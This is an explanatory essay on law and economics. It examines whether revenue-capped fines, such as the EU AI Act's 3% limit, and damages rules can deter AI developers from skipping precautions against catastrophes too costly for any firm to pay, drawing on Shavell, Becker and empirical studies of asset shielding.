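# Revenue-Based Fines and AI Harms Too Large for Any Company to Pay

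## What is a revenue-based fine, and what does it mean to be judgment-proof?

A revenue-based fine is one that the law sets or caps as a percentage of a company's yearly revenue, which EU law calls "turnover". The European Union has used such fines against price-fixing for more than sixty years, later extended them to data protection and online platforms, and now applies them to developers, the companies that train and supply AI models. These fines are at most a few percent of one year's revenue, or 10 percent in competition cases. Victims who win damages in court can collect more, but never more than the company's assets and insurance combined. The AI disasters that researchers fear most could cost many times either sum. A company that will never pay for most of a disaster has less reason to spend money preventing it.

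A cap is the largest fine a law lets an authority impose for one infringement. Authorities usually calculate the fine itself separately, as the procedure in the European Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2011) illustrates. The Commission starts with up to 30% of the company's yearly sales of the product concerned (for a cartel, usually 15 to 20%). It multiplies that amount by the number of years the infringement lasted, and for a cartel it adds a one-off 15 to 25% of a year's sales. It then adjusts the total for factors such as repeat offending. Finally, if the result is above 10% of the company's total turnover, the Commission cuts it to 10%. If a company sells only the cartel's product, a single year at 15% already exceeds this cap. The EU's AI Act has a lower cap for developers of general-purpose models, which the European Commission's *Article 101* gives as 3% of worldwide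 yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Both laws impose conduct-based fines, which a company owes for breaking a rule whether or not anyone is harmed. Damages are harm-based, so a company owes them only when harm occurs. This difference is important for rare disasters because an authority can collect a conduct-based fine before a disaster happens, while the company is still solvent.

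### Why legislators chose a percentage of revenue

A fixed fine that would ruin a small firm can be trivial to a large one. Viviane Reding, then vice-president of the European Commission, made this point about Google while arguing for new data-protection law. France had fined Google 0.0003% of its 2012 global turnover over its privacy policy, an amount Reding called "pocket money". A cap of 2% of turnover would have meant €731 million, she said in a speech reported by TheJournal.ie.

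Europe's national competition agencies had already settled on the same reasoning in the European Competition Authorities' *Pecuniary sanctions imposed on undertakings for infringements of antitrust law* (2008). They agreed that the maximum fine should reflect the offender's economic size, so that it deters a large company and stays proportionate for a small one. They recommended using the turnover of the whole corporate group, partly to stop groups from evading large fines by placing their riskiest business in a subsidiary with hardly any sales. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to data protection in February 2025, in a case about a Danish furniture retailer. It ruled that an authority may calculate the fine on the global turnover of the entire group (Pingen, 2025, *ECJ*), and that the authority must also weigh the "material economic capacity" of the company it is fining (Newman,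 2025, *GDPR fines must factor in a company's 'economic capacity'*).

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects in *The EU's Fine Regime Is a Costly Policy Problem* (2026) that basing fines on global sales disproportionately affects American technology firms, because they have the largest sales outside Europe. That is a fair description of the effect, but a fine based only on European sales would again be small compared with these firms' resources, which was Reding's original complaint.

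Revenue is also easy to observe. *Penalising on the basis of the severity of the offence* (Katsoulacos, Motchenkova and Ulph, 2017) compares what an authority must know to calculate different kinds of cartel fine. A revenue-based fine requires the companies' turnover, which is public. A fine that takes away the cartel's illegal gain requires estimates of the members' costs and of what the price and sales volume would have been without the cartel. A fine equal to the damage also requires a model of customers' demand. Nobody can observe these quantities directly, and companies can appeal against every estimate. The paper attributes the popularity of the simple revenue-based fine to its convenience, but rates its effect on welfare as poor.

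Revenue is an even more convenient basis for fines when the company develops AI. If a developer skips a required safety test and nothing goes wrong, there is no damage to measure, but the fine can still be based on revenue. However, an AI developer's revenue is less public than a listed manufacturer's. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion, about $20 billion below earlier reports. Annualized revenue, or "run rate", is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. An authority can demand the company's accounts instead of relying on the press, but a $20 billion difference in actual annual revenue would change a 3% cap by $600 million.

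Revenue does not measure a company's ability to pay, because a company can have high sales but few assets. Competition law makes some allowance for this. In exceptional circumstances, the European Commission may reduce a fine if the company proves that paying it would seriously endanger its viability. A fine can therefore be lower than the cap because the company can't afford more.

### What "judgment-proof" means

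The economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the standard treatment of the subject, calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what it legally owes. Some lawyers use the term only for people who own nothing, but in Shavell's wider sense even a rich company is judgment-proof if it owes more than its assets and insurance combined. Here the term covers fines as well as damages.

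In Shavell's smallest example, a person with $30,000 might cause an accident that does $100,000 of harm. This person will treat the accident like one that does $30,000 of harm, since that is all anyone can take from them. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $1,000, but the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, is only $300. In another of his examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets decides whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

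Economists use the word "care" for anything a company spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. For an AI developer, care might mean more testing before a release, better protection against theft of the model, or a delay that loses it customers. The law can encourage care through two main liability rules. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Limited assets weaken both rules, though not equally, as Shavell's model shows.

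Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the liability, and opinion on AI developers has shifted with the sum considered. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommended compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI accidents partly because developers would be unable to pay for them. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, then asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly what insurers could feasibly cover. The large technology companies almost certainly could, but the start-ups plausibly could not, because most of their value lay in software, know-how and brand, which fetch little in a bankruptcy, and in staff who were free to leave. Trout concluded, with some surprise, that lack of assets was not the industry's most important distortion.

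The start-ups have grown much larger since then. Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, gives revenue of $33.1 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-offering documents as showing $131 billion on hand. Anthropic therefore no longer looks judgment-proof against $20 billion in damages. But if it failed, victims might have to share its cash with suppliers and landlords, because the company has also committed itself to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A catastrophe could also cause far more than $20 billion in damages. If the damages were $1 trillion, all of Anthropic's cash would cover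 about an eighth of them.

### Four sizes of harm

Who can pay, and so which legal tool has any chance of working, depends on how large the harm is compared with the company and with everyone standing behind it. Four sizes need separate treatment:

1. Harm below the cap. An authority can impose a fine as large as the damage, and the company can pay it out of a year's revenue.
2. Harm above the cap but within the company's assets. The fine is now smaller than the damage. A court can still make the company pay in full, provided the victims can prove their case.
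3. Harm above the company's assets but within reach of an insurance pool or a state. The company is judgment-proof. Victims may still receive compensation, but much of the money comes from other insured companies or from taxpayers.
4. Harm beyond any payer. No pool or treasury could make the loss good. At the far end, where humanity does not survive, nobody is left to collect.

The AI industry's own leaders discuss harms of the last size. Trout collects their statements, including a warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". Even if that outcome is unlikely, no one would be left to make or receive a payment due after it.

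The boundaries between the sizes of harm depend on who is paying. Google could cover a $20 billion loss from its assets, but the same loss would bankrupt a small start-up. The upper limit of the third size is especially vague, because a rich state can borrow far more than any insurance pool can hold but might refuse to. A developer also doesn't know beforehand which size of harm it is risking. If a lapse in security lets thieves steal a model, they might use it to commit a few frauds or to shut down a country's power grid.

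### The example developer

A single invented company makes it possible to compare fines, insurance and other tools on equal terms. Call it the example developer. Its figures are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic and a realistic scale:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $40 billion |
| Reachable assets | $60 billion |
| Cap on a fine (3% of revenue) | $1.2 billion |
| Possible harm | $1 trillion |
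| Yearly chance of the harm without precautions | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly chance of the harm with precautions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yearly cost of the precautions | $600 million |

The revenue is near the lower end of what the two best-known AI start-ups now earn. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion in August 2026 and, based on press reports, Anthropic's at $65 billion at the end of July. The 3% comes from the AI Act, whose €15 million alternative doesn't affect the fine for a company this large.

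"Reachable assets" are what a court or authority could turn into money for claimants, not counting insurance: cash, chips, buildings, and whatever a buyer would pay for the software. They are worth much less than investors' valuation of a company. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, as Trout notes, after a year in which it had revenue of $3.7 billion and, by one estimate, lost $5 billion. Most of such a valuation rests on expected future profits, and much of it could vanish in the week after a disaster. Owners care about losing those profits, and Trout objects to models of judgment-proof companies that ignore this. The $60 billion figure excludes them because it measures what others could collect, which may be less than what the owners stand to lose.

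For this company, the first size of harm ends at the $1.2 billion cap and the second at the company's $60 billion in assets. The possible harm of $1 trillion is more than 800 times the cap and almost 17 times the assets. It is also fifty times the $20 billion that Trout thought insurers could cover, so it belongs to the third size only because a rich state might pay, and without such a state it would belong to the fourth.

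Are the precautions worth their cost? For society as a whole the test is whether they lower the sum of two things, the cost of care and the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability). Without precautions:

$0 + (1/1,000 × $1 trillion) = $1 billion a year.

With precautions:

$600 million + (1/10,000 × $1 trillion) = $700 million a year.

The precautions cost $600 million a year and reduce expected harm by $900 million a year, so society is $300 million a year better off. They are worth taking although, in 999 years out of 1,000, the disaster would not happen even without them.

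With the same probabilities, the precautions are worth their cost as long as the harm is above roughly $667 billion, so the result does not depend on the exact size of the disaster. The probabilities are the weaker part of the calculation, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate them. If the precautions lowered the yearly chance of disaster by less than 6 in 10,000, instead of the assumed 9, they would cost more than they saved. The calculation also treats one loss of $1 trillion as no worse than a thousand losses of $1 billion. Most people would probably think it worse, since a society can recover more easily from scattered losses than from a single enormous one. On that view, the precautions are worth more than $900 million a year.

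## How large must a fine be to deter a breach?

The example developer's precautions cost $600 million a year and reduce expected harm to society by $900 million a year. The company bears the whole cost and gets little of the benefit, so it needs another reason to take the precautions. A fine can provide one if it is large enough and likely enough. In a 1968 essay, the economist Gary Becker worked out how a fine's size and likelihood combine, and most later research on penalties builds on his analysis.

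Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, does without any special theory of the criminal mind. People break the law when they expect to do better that way than by putting their time and money into something else. Suppose a breach brings a gain *g*, and the offender has to pay a fine *F* with probability *p*. On average the offender keeps *g* − *p* × *F*. The breach stops paying once *p* × *F* is more than *g*, so the fine deters when

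*F* > *g* / *p*

If authorities catch one breach in four, the fine must be more than four times the gain from a breach, because it also has to offset the gains from the three breaches that nobody caught. This calculation assumes that the offender cares only about the average outcome. A lower fine will deter someone who dislikes risk, but deterring someone who enjoys it will take a higher one.

A legislator can also start from the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of penalties, give the formula for a harm-based payment as

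*F* = *h* / *p*

Here *h* is the harm, and *p* is the probability that whoever caused it has to pay. If a factory does $10 million of damage and has a one-in-four chance of having to pay, it should owe $40 million when an authority catches it. Its expected payment is then $10 million, the same as the damage.

The first formula makes a breach unprofitable, regardless of how much harm it does. The second charges the company for the full harm, so the company goes ahead only when its gain is greater. Economists generally count it as an advantage that the second formula permits acts worth more than the damage they do.

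### Why a fine for conduct can be much smaller than the harm

Suppose nobody escapes payment, so *p* is 1. A harm-based payment for the example developer's catastrophe would be $1 trillion, far more than the company owns. A conduct-based fine for skipping the precautions would have to be only slightly above $600 million a year. Either would persuade the company to take the precautions if it could pay the sum. The amounts differ so much because the company would owe the first only in the rare year when disaster strikes, but the second in every year it went without precautions.

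Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of an act that is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If people have to pay only when harm occurs, the threat deters only those with assets of at least 500, since 10% of 500 is 50. If the law instead penalizes the act every time, whether or not it causes harm, assets of 50 are enough.

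This difference grows as the harm becomes rarer. The example developer has $60 billion in assets, but it would need about $667 billion for the threat of damages alone to make the precautions worth their cost. A conduct-based fine only has to outweigh what the company gains by skipping the precaution, after allowing for the chance that it isn't caught, so the fine can be smaller than the damage from a catastrophe. This is the main reason to think that fines could deter harms too large for any company to pay for.

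### The fine the example developer would have to face

In practice authorities miss breaches, lose cases and settle for less. If the example developer has a 50% chance of being fined, the fine that cancels its savings is

$600 million / 0.5 = $1.2 billion

This equals the cap of $1.2 billion. The largest lawful fine therefore leaves the company indifferent between taking the precautions and skipping them, and if skipping them saved any more, the company would have a financial incentive to breach. If the chance of being fined is 25%, the required fine is $2.4 billion, which is 6% of revenue and twice the cap.

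A 50% chance is also hard to achieve, because the authority has to discover the breach, prove it, and defend the fine on appeal. If it succeeds at each stage 80% of the time, the overall chance is about 51%. Most estimates by economists put the share of cartels that authorities catch well below half.

The gain can also be larger than one year's savings. Suppose the company skips the precautions for three years and then faces a single investigation with a 50% chance of ending in a fine. It has saved $1.8 billion, so the break-even fine is $3.6 billion. The cap doesn't rise with the length of the breach, because it is a percentage of one year's revenue. If the company were instead inspected every year, with a separate 50% chance of a fine each time, the break-even fine would stay at $1.2 billion.

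Saving money may tempt a developer less than releasing early. A developer that skips months of testing can release its model before its competitors do and win customers who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. If that is worth $5 billion and the chance of being fined is 50%, the required fine is $10 billion, a quarter of the company's yearly revenue.

| What the company gains | Fine needed if it is certain | At a 50% chance | At a 25% chance |
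|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million (one year's savings) | $0.6 billion (1.5% of revenue) | $1.2 billion (3%) | $2.4 billion (6%) |
| $1.8 billion (three years' savings, one fine) | $1.8 billion (4.5%) | $3.6 billion (9%) | $7.2 billion (18%) |
| $5 billion (releasing first) | $5 billion (12.5%) | $10 billion (25%) | $20 billion (50%) |

The company could pay every fine in this table, since the largest, $20 billion, is a third of its reachable assets. But the 3% cap allows only two of the nine fines, and one of those would only make the company break even on the breach. For breaches of this size, the cap prevents deterrence because it is set well below what the company could pay.

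The cap also stops an authority from using larger fines, the usual remedy for weak detection. Becker pointed out that if offenders care only about the average fine they can expect, an authority can halve the chance of catching them, double the fine, and deter just as many while spending less on investigators. Taken to its limit, the argument supports enormous fines that authorities almost never impose. If an authority could take all of the example developer's $60 billion, a 1% chance of a fine would cancel $600 million in savings. With a cap of $1.2 billion, the authority needs a 50% chance.

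There are good reasons to keep fines well below that limit. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, which would lower *p* again. Polinsky and Shavell add that penalties should leave offenders a reason to choose the less harmful of two offences. If a company would lose everything for filing a report late, the fine would give it no further reason to run the test. These arguments support keeping fines in proportion to the breach, but they don't show that 3% is the right maximum.

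### What the authority must know, see and do in time

A conduct-based fine is only as useful as the rule it enforces. If the rule requires $600 million worth of useless tests, a perfectly calculated fine will make the company pay for them. The authority therefore has to know which precautions make a catastrophe less likely.

Shavell treats this as the main weakness of acting before harm occurs. The less the state knows about a danger compared with the people creating it, the more sense it makes to wait, because the harm is evidence of how dangerous the act was. In one of Shavell's examples, officials who have no idea how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire will struggle to set a penalty for leaving it there, but they can measure an injury. Acting before harm makes more sense when the state knows more, as when officials have learned that an insecticide causes cancer and its users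 have not.

AI developers usually know more about their own models than any authority does, which by this reasoning favours waiting until harm occurs before fining them. That may well be right for ordinary accidents. But in a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the authority would learn which precautions were right only after the loss that the law was supposed to prevent, and the company couldn't pay for that loss. An authority that fines companies for their conduct can act before the harm occurs, though it will sometimes favour the wrong precautions.

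The legal scholar Robert Cooter reached a similar rule by another route in 1984. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a short notice in the journal *Regulation*, summarizes his theory. Cooter distinguishes a sanction, a penalty for doing what the law forbids, from a price, money owed for doing what the law permits. He argues that officials should use sanctions when they know what good conduct looks like but cannot measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know what good conduct looks like. Nobody can measure the harm from an AI catastrophe in advance, which favors sanctions. It is much less clear whether officials know what good conduct looks like. They probably do for some precautions, such as protecting a model against theft, and probably don't for others, such as deciding which test results should stop a release.

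Even with a good rule, the authority has to notice when a company breaks it. This can be easier than tracing harm. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that an inspector may find it simpler to check whether an oil shipper maintains its tanks than to discover which ship leaked. It can also be harder, since the police catch a driver who has crashed more easily than one who was speeding. AI precautions probably include both kinds. An inspector can find out that a developer skipped a required test by asking for the report, but if the developer ran the test carelessly, someone has to judge whether the report is any good.

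Such judgments will sometimes be wrong, and mistakes in either direction weaken deterrence. When the authority clears a guilty company, breaking the rule becomes cheaper. When it fines an innocent one, obeying the rule becomes less worthwhile, because the company might have to pay anyway. In Polinsky and Shavell's model the two errors add up. If *a* is the chance that an investigation clears a company that broke the rule, and *c* is the chance that it condemns one that obeyed, the fine must exceed

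*g* / [*p* × (1 − *a* − *c*)]

where *p* is now the chance of an investigation. Suppose the example developer has a 50% chance of facing one, and investigators make each kind of mistake 10% of the time. The required fine rises from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion, which is above the cap.

Delay has a similar effect, because the company enjoys its savings now and pays the fine later. If it can earn 10% a year on its money and the fine comes four years after the breach, a fine of $1.2 billion has to grow to about $1.76 billion to deter as much. The catastrophe could also happen before the fine is imposed. At 1 chance in 1,000 a year, even a slow authority would usually impose its fine first, but this assumes the yearly chance stays the same. If each new model is more dangerous than the last, the company may already be selling a riskier model by the time it is fined for skipping tests on an earlier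 one.

### Should the penalty follow the harm instead of the gain?

So far the required fine has depended on the company's gain, which the authority has to estimate. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argue that this is a serious weakness. Suppose an act brings someone $1,000 and a court estimates the gain at $950. If the court takes only $950, the person keeps a $50 profit and will commit the act whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. A payment based on harm would deter the act even if the court estimated the harm poorly, because the harm is much larger than the gain.

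In an imaginary population of a million people, whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100, courts could misjudge both by up to $1. Basing payments on gain then cut total welfare by 32% from its best possible level, while basing them on harm cut it by less than 1%. When courts could misjudge harm by up to $25 but gain by only up to $1, the losses were 35% for payments based on gain and 4% for payments based on harm.

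The same problem arises with the example developer. Suppose the authority estimates that the company saves $570 million a year by skipping the precautions, when it actually saves $600 million. Expecting to catch half of all breaches, the authority sets the fine at $1.14 billion, which makes the expected penalty $570 million a year. The company then gains $30 million a year by skipping the precautions, while society bears an extra $900 million a year in expected harm.

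Polinsky and Shavell's paper also argues against basing payments on gain when harm is only probable. Suppose an act brings in $100 and has a 50% chance of doing $500 of harm. If the person has to give up the $100 only when harm occurs, the expected payment is $50 and the act is still profitable. Deterrence would be much weaker for a rare catastrophe. A developer that had to return one year's savings of $600 million only after a disaster would face an expected payment of $600,000 a year. The objection is correct, but it applies to payments that are due only after harm occurs. A conduct-based fine is due for the breach itself, and dividing by *p* already accounts for breaches that go unpunished.

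The argument from errors is harder to answer, but one reply is that authorities can estimate gains quite well. Economists writing for VoxEU, a website on economic policy, argue that they can now estimate the illegal profits of cartels "with reasonable precision", as they already do when courts assess damages. Polinsky and Shavell themselves accept that the money a factory saves by not installing pollution controls may be easier to work out than the harm to its neighbours. Several American statutes already base penalties on gains. A racketeering statute allows fines of up to twice the gross profits from an offence, and an environmental statute requires penalties at least equal to the economic value of the delay in complying. For an AI developer, the cost of a skipped test should be fairly easy to find from budgets and the price of computing, but the value of releasing first is much harder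 to estimate.

A stronger reply is that harm is even harder to estimate here. When companies know in advance which way the authority will err, Polinsky and Shavell can show that harm is the better basis only if the errors in measuring it are small enough. Nobody can promise that for the AI catastrophes in question. An authority might think the precautions lower the yearly chance of disaster by 3 in 10,000 when the true figure is 9 in 10,000. It would then estimate the expected harm from skipping them at $300 million a year instead of $900 million, and a fine based on that estimate would be far too low.

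The best solution is probably to add a margin to the estimated gain, so that the penalty deters even if the estimate is too low. Polinsky and Shavell recommend this near the end of their paper, partly because smaller payments cost less to impose than payments for the full harm. If the example developer has a 50% chance of having to pay, a fine of $1.8 billion deters it as long as its true savings are below $900 million. The authority's estimate of $600 million could therefore be a third below the true figure and the fine would still work. Precautions that cost more than $900 million would not be worth taking. Shavell's approach, which charges for the expected harm of the act, would also give a fine of $1.8 billion. But a cap of $1.2 billion leaves the authority no room for a margin.

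### When a fine becomes a price

Becker's model assumes that a fine can only discourage the behaviour it punishes. The best-known evidence against this is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. The study introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose significantly, and it did not fall back when the fine was later removed.

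Gneezy and Rustichini explain this by what parents learned from the fine. Before it, nobody had told parents what would happen if they were late. Afterwards they knew they would be fined 10 shekels, and many seem to have decided that this was a fair price for extra childcare. In Cooter's terms, the centres had meant to impose a sanction but had set a price.

It is uncertain how far this applies to companies. The fine was tiny, and the parents had been arriving on time at least partly out of consideration for the teachers. A large company already employs people to work out what breaking a rule would cost, so a fine probably changes their calculations more than their view of the rule. The study is also not evidence that a fine of several times the gain would backfire. Still, AI developers have reasons besides the law to take precautions. Some of their staff care about safety for its own sake,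 and managers may fear a scandal more than a regulator. A small fine could weaken those motives by letting a manager argue that the company has paid for the right to skip a test.

A company can also deliberately treat a fine as a price. If releasing first is worth $5 billion to the example developer, it can break the rule, pay the maximum fine of $1.2 billion and keep $3.8 billion, even if it is certain to be caught. Authorities normally respond by imposing larger fines for deliberate and repeated breaches, which is how Cooter expects a true sanction to work. Under a 3% cap, they cannot raise the developer's fine above $1.2 billion.

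## What happens to care when the harm exceeds the firm's assets?

Unlike the fines, damages are not capped at 3% of revenue. If the example developer caused the $1 trillion catastrophe, a court could take the company's entire $60 billion in assets, fifty times the largest fine. Shavell modeled how much care a company takes when it can lose no more than its assets.

### Shavell's model

An injurer, meaning anyone whose activity might harm others, chooses how much to spend on care. Call this spending *x*, the probability of an accident at that level of care *p*(*x*), and the harm *h*. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

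*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Under strict liability, an injurer who can pay for all the harm faces exactly this sum and chooses the same level of care. Now suppose the injurer has assets *y*, which are smaller than *h*. Nobody can collect more than *y*, so the injurer minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*

The injurer spends on care until another dollar would save less than a dollar in expected payments. It reaches that point sooner when it stands to pay only its assets, *y*, rather than the full harm, *h*. Care therefore rises with assets, and an injurer with very few assets takes no care.

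The example developer can take its precautions or skip them. Under strict liability, its yearly costs without precautions are

$0 + (1/1,000 × $60 billion) = $60 million

and with precautions they are

$600 million + (1/10,000 × $60 billion) = $606 million.

The precautions cost $600 million but reduce the company's expected payment by only $54 million a year, so the company skips them. Even a 50% chance of the capped fine would give it eleven times as strong an incentive to take them.

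A judgment-proof company still has a reason to take cheap precautions. The example developer's assets are 6% of the possible harm, so it will spend up to 6 cents to prevent a dollar of expected harm. A measure that lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000 is worth $100 million a year to society, and the company will adopt it if it costs less than $6 million a year.

A company has less incentive to make a disaster smaller than to make it less likely. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would limit the damage to $200 billion instead of $1 trillion. The system would reduce expected harm by $800 million a year, but the company would gain nothing from it, since it would lose its $60 billion either way. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, review research finding that when one kind of precaution makes accidents rarer and another makes them smaller,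 injurers with assets below a certain level spend nothing on the second kind.

### Why negligence holds up longer

Under strict liability, taking care only makes a company less likely to have to pay, whereas under negligence a company that takes enough care owes nothing, so it gains more from being careful. Shavell shows that under negligence, injurers therefore start taking full care at a level of assets that is below the harm and at which strict liability would still lead to too little care. J. S. Summers made this point earlier in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), as Shavell acknowledges.

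A negligence rule helps more when precautions leave more risk, because a developer that takes them is excused from paying for any harm that still occurs. The example developer's precautions remove nine-tenths of the risk, so this protection is worth little. The developer would need $600 billion in assets before it took them under negligence, compared with about $667 billion under strict liability. The gap is wider for a precaution that costs $300 million a year and halves the chance of disaster. The developer would then need $300 billion under negligence and $600 billion under strict liability. With $60 billion, it would skip the precautions in both examples under either rule.

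Even this advantage can disappear. Courts often make a careless company pay only for harm that proper care would have prevented. *Disappearing defendants versus judgment-proof injurers* (2008) shows that negligence can then produce worse results than strict liability. For the example developer the two rules become equally weak, because it would no longer pay for the disasters that would have happened anyway:

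| Precaution | Assets needed under strict liability | Under negligence | Under negligence, paying only for preventable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million a year, removes nine-tenths of the risk | $667 billion | $600 billion | $667 billion |
| $300 million a year, removes half of the risk | $600 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |

Ganuza and Gomez propose that courts require less care from injurers who cannot pay for the harm they cause. If a court excuses the example developer only when it has spent $600 million on precautions, the company will take none and accept an expected payment of $60 million. If the court required only $50 million worth of precautions, the company would take them, because they cost less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to pay. This would produce some care instead of none, though much less than society needs.

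### When spending on care uses up the assets

In Shavell's model, care is effort, such as a driver's attention, and doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. If care costs money, the money spent on it is no longer there for victims to collect. Shavell thought this made little difference, but in 1990 the economist Randolph Beard showed that it can lead a company to take too much care.

A company that is only slightly too poor to pay for a harm can spend more on care than is best for society. Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain why in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*. Suppose an accident would bankrupt a company and has a 30% chance of happening. A dollar that the company keeps has a 30% chance of going to victims, so a dollar spent on care costs the owners only 70 cents on average, and victims bear the other 30 cents. This discount can outweigh the effect of limited liability,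 which reduces the company's incentive to take care.

Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, object that sensible owners would not leave the unspent dollar in the company. They would pay it to themselves as a dividend, which victims could not reach, so a dollar spent on care would again cost them a full dollar. The objection is weaker for a fast-growing company that keeps its cash to buy computing. In any case, Beard's effect is tiny for rare disasters. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the discount on the example developer's $600 million of precautions is $60,000.

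### Too much activity and too many gambles

A judgment-proof company may also do things that it should not do even with great care. Suppose all of the example developer's risk comes from one new model, which would earn $500 million a year before the cost of any precautions. Releasing the model costs society at least $700 million a year in precautions and remaining expected harm, so the company should not release it. But if the company releases it without precautions, it expects to pay only $60 million a year, which leaves it $440 million a year better off.

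Under a negligence rule, even a company with unlimited assets can profit from releasing a model that leaves society worse off because, as Shavell points out, a careful company pays nothing for the harm it still causes. If the model earned $650 million, such a company could spend $600 million on precautions and make $50 million from the release, even though society would lose by it.

Limited liability also makes bad gambles attractive, because the owners keep all the gains and bear only part of the losses. A decision might have a 90% chance of earning the example developer $10 billion and a 10% chance of doing $200 billion of damage. On average, it would cost the world $11 billion. The owners would expect to gain $9 billion and lose $6 billion, because they have a 10% chance of losing the company's $60 billion in assets. The gamble is therefore worth $3 billion to them. If bad luck had already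 reduced the company's assets to $10 billion, it would be worth $8 billion.

### Putting assets out of reach

Owners can also reduce what a court can take. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) describes how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents rose by 41%. A taxi company's main asset was its medallion, a licence worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed against their medallions, which gave the lender first claim on them, and split large fleets into companies with two or three medallions each. A man left permanently disabled by an accident won $3.2 million from a jury but settled for $132,000.

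In an example from Che and Spier, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion, earns $200 with it, and has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the lender ranks ahead of victims, it takes the medallion after an accident and the victims get $200. If the victims rank first, they get all $500, and the lender charges more interest to cover its risk. Putting the lender first makes the owner $30 better off on average and the victims $30 worse off. The owner can gain still more by borrowing more than the business needs and withdrawing the excess.

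If the example developer borrowed $40 billion against its chips and buildings and paid the money to its shareholders, victims could reach only $20 billion. The precautions would then save the company $18 million a year instead of $54 million. This works only if the money leaves the company, since victims could claim any cash it kept. Che and Spier would therefore limit how much debt can rank ahead of victims.

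A firm can also put its dangerous work into a separate company. When the United States removed most limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into single-ship companies. According to figures that van ’t Veld and colleagues cite, such companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers in American trade in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Part of the rise may have other causes, since the second figure comes only a year after the law.

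Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. Changes in the law in the early 1970s had made companies more likely to have to pay workers who became ill from their jobs. The study found that between 1967 and 1980, small firms entered industries at a higher rate where workers more often came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens. Che and Spier report the overall effect as a 20% increase in the number of small corporations.

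Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that large companies had handed their most dangerous work to small ones, which could disappear before the illnesses emerged. But they counted new firms and did not trace who had done the work before. Another explanation, from Van 't Veld and colleagues, is that small firms could undercut large ones because they did not expect to pay for the harm. In either case, more of the dangerous work ended up with firms that could not pay.

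Later research is divided. In *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, Barney, Edwards and Ringleb again found more production by small firms where workers handled hazardous materials, though Ringleb had also worked on the earlier study. Che and Spier cite a 2002 study of oil shipping, which found that companies instead brought more of the work in-house after liability increased. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states with different liability laws and finds that strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. Liability can therefore improve care overall even when some companies escape liability.

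*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) has a cleaner test, because a single court ruling changed the liability of some companies and not others. A 1980 American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million. If a subsidiary could not pay, courts in some regions held its parent company liable whenever the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. Courts elsewhere held the parent liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected the broader rule, leaving parents liable only if they had abused the corporate form or had run the polluting plant themselves.

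The study followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. It compared plants where the ruling had reduced the parent's liability with plants where it had changed little, including plants with the same parent and chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose by 5 to 9% at the affected plants, and by about 17% at those with publicly traded parents. The affected plants made 15 to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution, and they did not produce more. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, where the parent's liability mattered most. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional boom is an unlikely explanation.

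This is good evidence for Shavell's mechanism, since care fell when owners had less to lose. The effect was moderate, probably because other rules still applied to the plants and the parent companies could still lose the subsidiary. The harms were far smaller than those of an AI catastrophe.

### Making shareholders or lenders pay

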